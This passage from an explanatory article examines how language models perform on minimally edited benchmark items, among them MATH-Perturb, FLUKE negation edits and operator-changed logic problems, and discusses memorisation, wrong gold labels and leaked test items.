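| Is the main verb progressive ("is distracting")? | 49% / 57% | 62% / 84% |
| Does it contain an irregular past-tense verb? | 63% / 91% | 82% / 96% |

Neither model copied the label often enough to noticeably lower its accuracy, and both usually did better with the twin. DecodingTrust concludes that the models understand how the two texts differ.

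A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the model picks an answer different from the twin's. The grammar questions have only two possible answers, and the twin always has the opposite one, so this strategy would score 100% without any knowledge of grammar. On SNLI, it would rule out one of three labels. Including some twins with the same label would have tested this explanation.

### When a small edit makes the known method wrong

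Editing a mathematics problem can change its answer with or without changing the method needed to solve it. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of problems from American high school competitions. They made two versions of each problem, a simple edit that the original method still solves and a hard edit that requires a different method. Both edits change the answer, and a second person checked every solution.

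In one original problem, three of ten people seated around a table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible choices, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. There are now 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be second, and that person's two neighbours can present in either order, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

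| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The first three are reasoning models, and simple edits hardly affected them, so they had not just memorised the answers. All 18 models in the study did much worse on the hard edits, but these edits also make the problems more difficult, since the annotators aimed for problems that need deeper mathematics. A solver who had never seen the originals would probably do worse on the hard versions too, but there are no human scores to show by how much.

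The errors themselves are better evidence of recall. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions to hard edits of problems that the model could solve in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to a remembered method or assumption. If 40% held for all of o1-mini's errors, recall would account for about 9 points of the 16.5-point gap between its scores on simple and hard edits. With only 20 errors, the true figure could be from about 4 to 14 points.

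In one case, o1-mini recalled the original question instead of the method for solving it. The original problem was to find all integers that satisfy an equation, and the edited problem was to find only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini listed all the solutions it had found, although the original question was not in its prompt.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all the models with simple edits. On hard edits, where the original method no longer applies, the larger models solved many problems they had previously got wrong, but were misled on many they had previously solved. The net gain was under 5 points for most models.

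The strongest models in this comparison date from late 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. The models also had to work without running code, because a short search program can solve many of the problems.

### Negation edits and reasoning models

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested newer reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o made small edits, ranging from misspellings to changes of dialect, to items from six tasks, and people checked the results. Each task had about 100 edited items for each kind of edit.

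Most of the edits should leave the answer unchanged. Negation is the main exception. "They were not afraid of the robots" contradicts the original "They were afraid of the robots", but "They were not unafraid of the robots" does not. The negation results combine both kinds of negation.

The table shows the share of items on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, where lower is better. It gives separate figures for school mathematics problems, instructions such as "use two bullet points", and pronoun questions in the style of Winograd schemas.

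| Model | Mathematics, all edits | Mathematics, negation | Instructions, negation | Pronouns, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 15% | 24% | 21.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.7% | 15% | 22% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.5% | 18% | 24% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 7% | 23% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.0% | 9% | 23% | 30.6% |

On mathematics, negation changed results far more often than other edits did, and the two reasoning models were the most stable. With only 100 items, however, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o could be partly chance. Larger size alone did not make Llama 3.1 robust to negation, which changed the result on 22% of items with 8 billion parameters, 17% with 70 billion and 18% with 405 billion. Misspellings changed the result on 10% of items with 8 billion parameters and 2% with 70 billion.

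Otmakhova and colleagues interpret the mathematics failures as a sign of memorisation. The measure can't confirm this, because it treats the original problem's answer like any other wrong answer. It also counts a model's improvement on an edited problem as a failure.

The pronoun results suggest another explanation, which is that the items themselves may be faulty. BERT, fine-tuned on the task, changed its answer on 25.5% of the negation items, hardly more than GPT-5, although the two models differ greatly in ability. An edit can make a pronoun ambiguous, and a doubtful gold label can affect every model's score. Four people checked each pronoun item, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit to expect didn't consistently improve its results.

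A model could use the word "not" as a shortcut for identifying negation. *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by testing whether models can pick the negation of a whole sentence from four options. For "The man who owns the car is my neighbor", one wrong option is "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor". This option contains "not", but it does not negate the original sentence, because both could be true.

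### Logic problems with a changed operator

A program can calculate the new answer to an edited logic problem, which reduces the risk of a wrong gold label. *Beyond Surface Forms* started from symbolic versions of the problems. A program changed one operator, such as "or" to "and" or "greater than" to "less than", and a solver computed the new answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the matching sentence, for example by changing "right" to "left" in "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book".

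This method produces edits that change the answer and comparable edits that do not. The table shows how many points of accuracy five open models gained or lost on the edited problems compared with the originals. In FOLIO, a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from several statements, and in the ordering problems it must answer questions about the positions of objects.

| Model | FOLIO, same answer | FOLIO, new answer | Ordering, same answer | Ordering, new answer |
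|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | +2.8 | −13.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | +3.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | −4.1 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | +3.1 | −8.2 |

The edits were of the same kind in both conditions, so unusual wording can't easily explain the difference. Some drops were not statistically significant, including those of Gemma 12B and Llama on FOLIO. The models are also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

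To test for recall, the researchers counted how often a model gave the original answer to a problem whose answer had changed. They treated a rate significantly above 10% as evidence that the model relied on the original answer. On FOLIO, the rate was 27.5% for Gemma 27B and 15.9% for Qwen.

That threshold is too low. FOLIO has three possible answers, so a model that picks a wrong answer at random will pick the original answer half the time. The models' usual accuracy suggests that Gemma was wrong on roughly 42% of the changed problems and Qwen on roughly 35%, so random errors would produce the original answer about 21% of the time for Gemma and 17% for Qwen. Random errors alone could therefore explain Qwen's result, and recall could explain only a modest part of Gemma's. Changing the operator may also have made the problems harder, for example by making a clearly true conclusion uncertain.

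### Wrong labels and leaked test items

Wrong gold labels limit the consistency that even a perfect model can reach. If a share *e* of labels is wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model passes (1 − *e*)ᵏ of the sets with *k* items. With 3% of labels wrong, it would pass 94% of two-item sets, the size used in IMDb, but only 83% of six-item sets, about the size of BoolQ's. This could explain part of the difference in consistency between the two benchmarks, but it can't explain BoolQ's 10-point drop in accuracy unless the edited items have many more wrong labels than the originals.

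Leaked test items can distort results in either direction. If a model has seen the original items and their answers in training but not the edited ones, the gap between them will exaggerate its weakness. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model in the study by Huang and colleagues, shows this pattern:

| Source of the problem | Original | Simple edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | 32.3% | 7.3% |
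| MATH test set | 5.2% | 7.8% |

The model did well only on unedited problems from the training set, and it lost this advantage when an edit changed the problems but not the method for solving them. This pattern did not appear for o1-mini, which scored 93.9% on original problems from the training set and 94.8% on those from the test set.

If a model has also seen the edited items, the gap can close without any improvement in ability. The contrast sets for IMDb and BoolQ have been public since 2020, so newer models may have trained on them. Flan-T5's developers deliberately trained it on the training sets of every benchmark that Gupta and colleagues tested except CondaQA. This makes the benchmarks familiar to the model, though it is not the same as training on the test items. High scores from recent models on old contrast sets are therefore weaker evidence of ability than high scores on new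 edits, such as o1-mini's 95.0% on the simple mathematics edits. However, leakage can't easily explain why IMDb scores rose so much more than BoolQ scores, since both contrast sets were equally available.

Private data avoid most of this problem. Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) used unpublished WhatsApp messages in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, written by young people in Nairobi who mix English, Swahili and local slang. A version of GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.90 on messages where two annotators agreed on the sentiment, so its skill at sentiment analysis extends beyond public film reviews.

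GPT-4 then rewrote messages to reverse their sentiment, turning "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") into "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea"). Both versions of GPT-4 in the study gave every rewritten message a valid label. Several open models, most notably Llama 3 8B, often did not, with valid labels for as few as 37.6% of messages. Accuracy calculated only on valid answers would leave out these failures.
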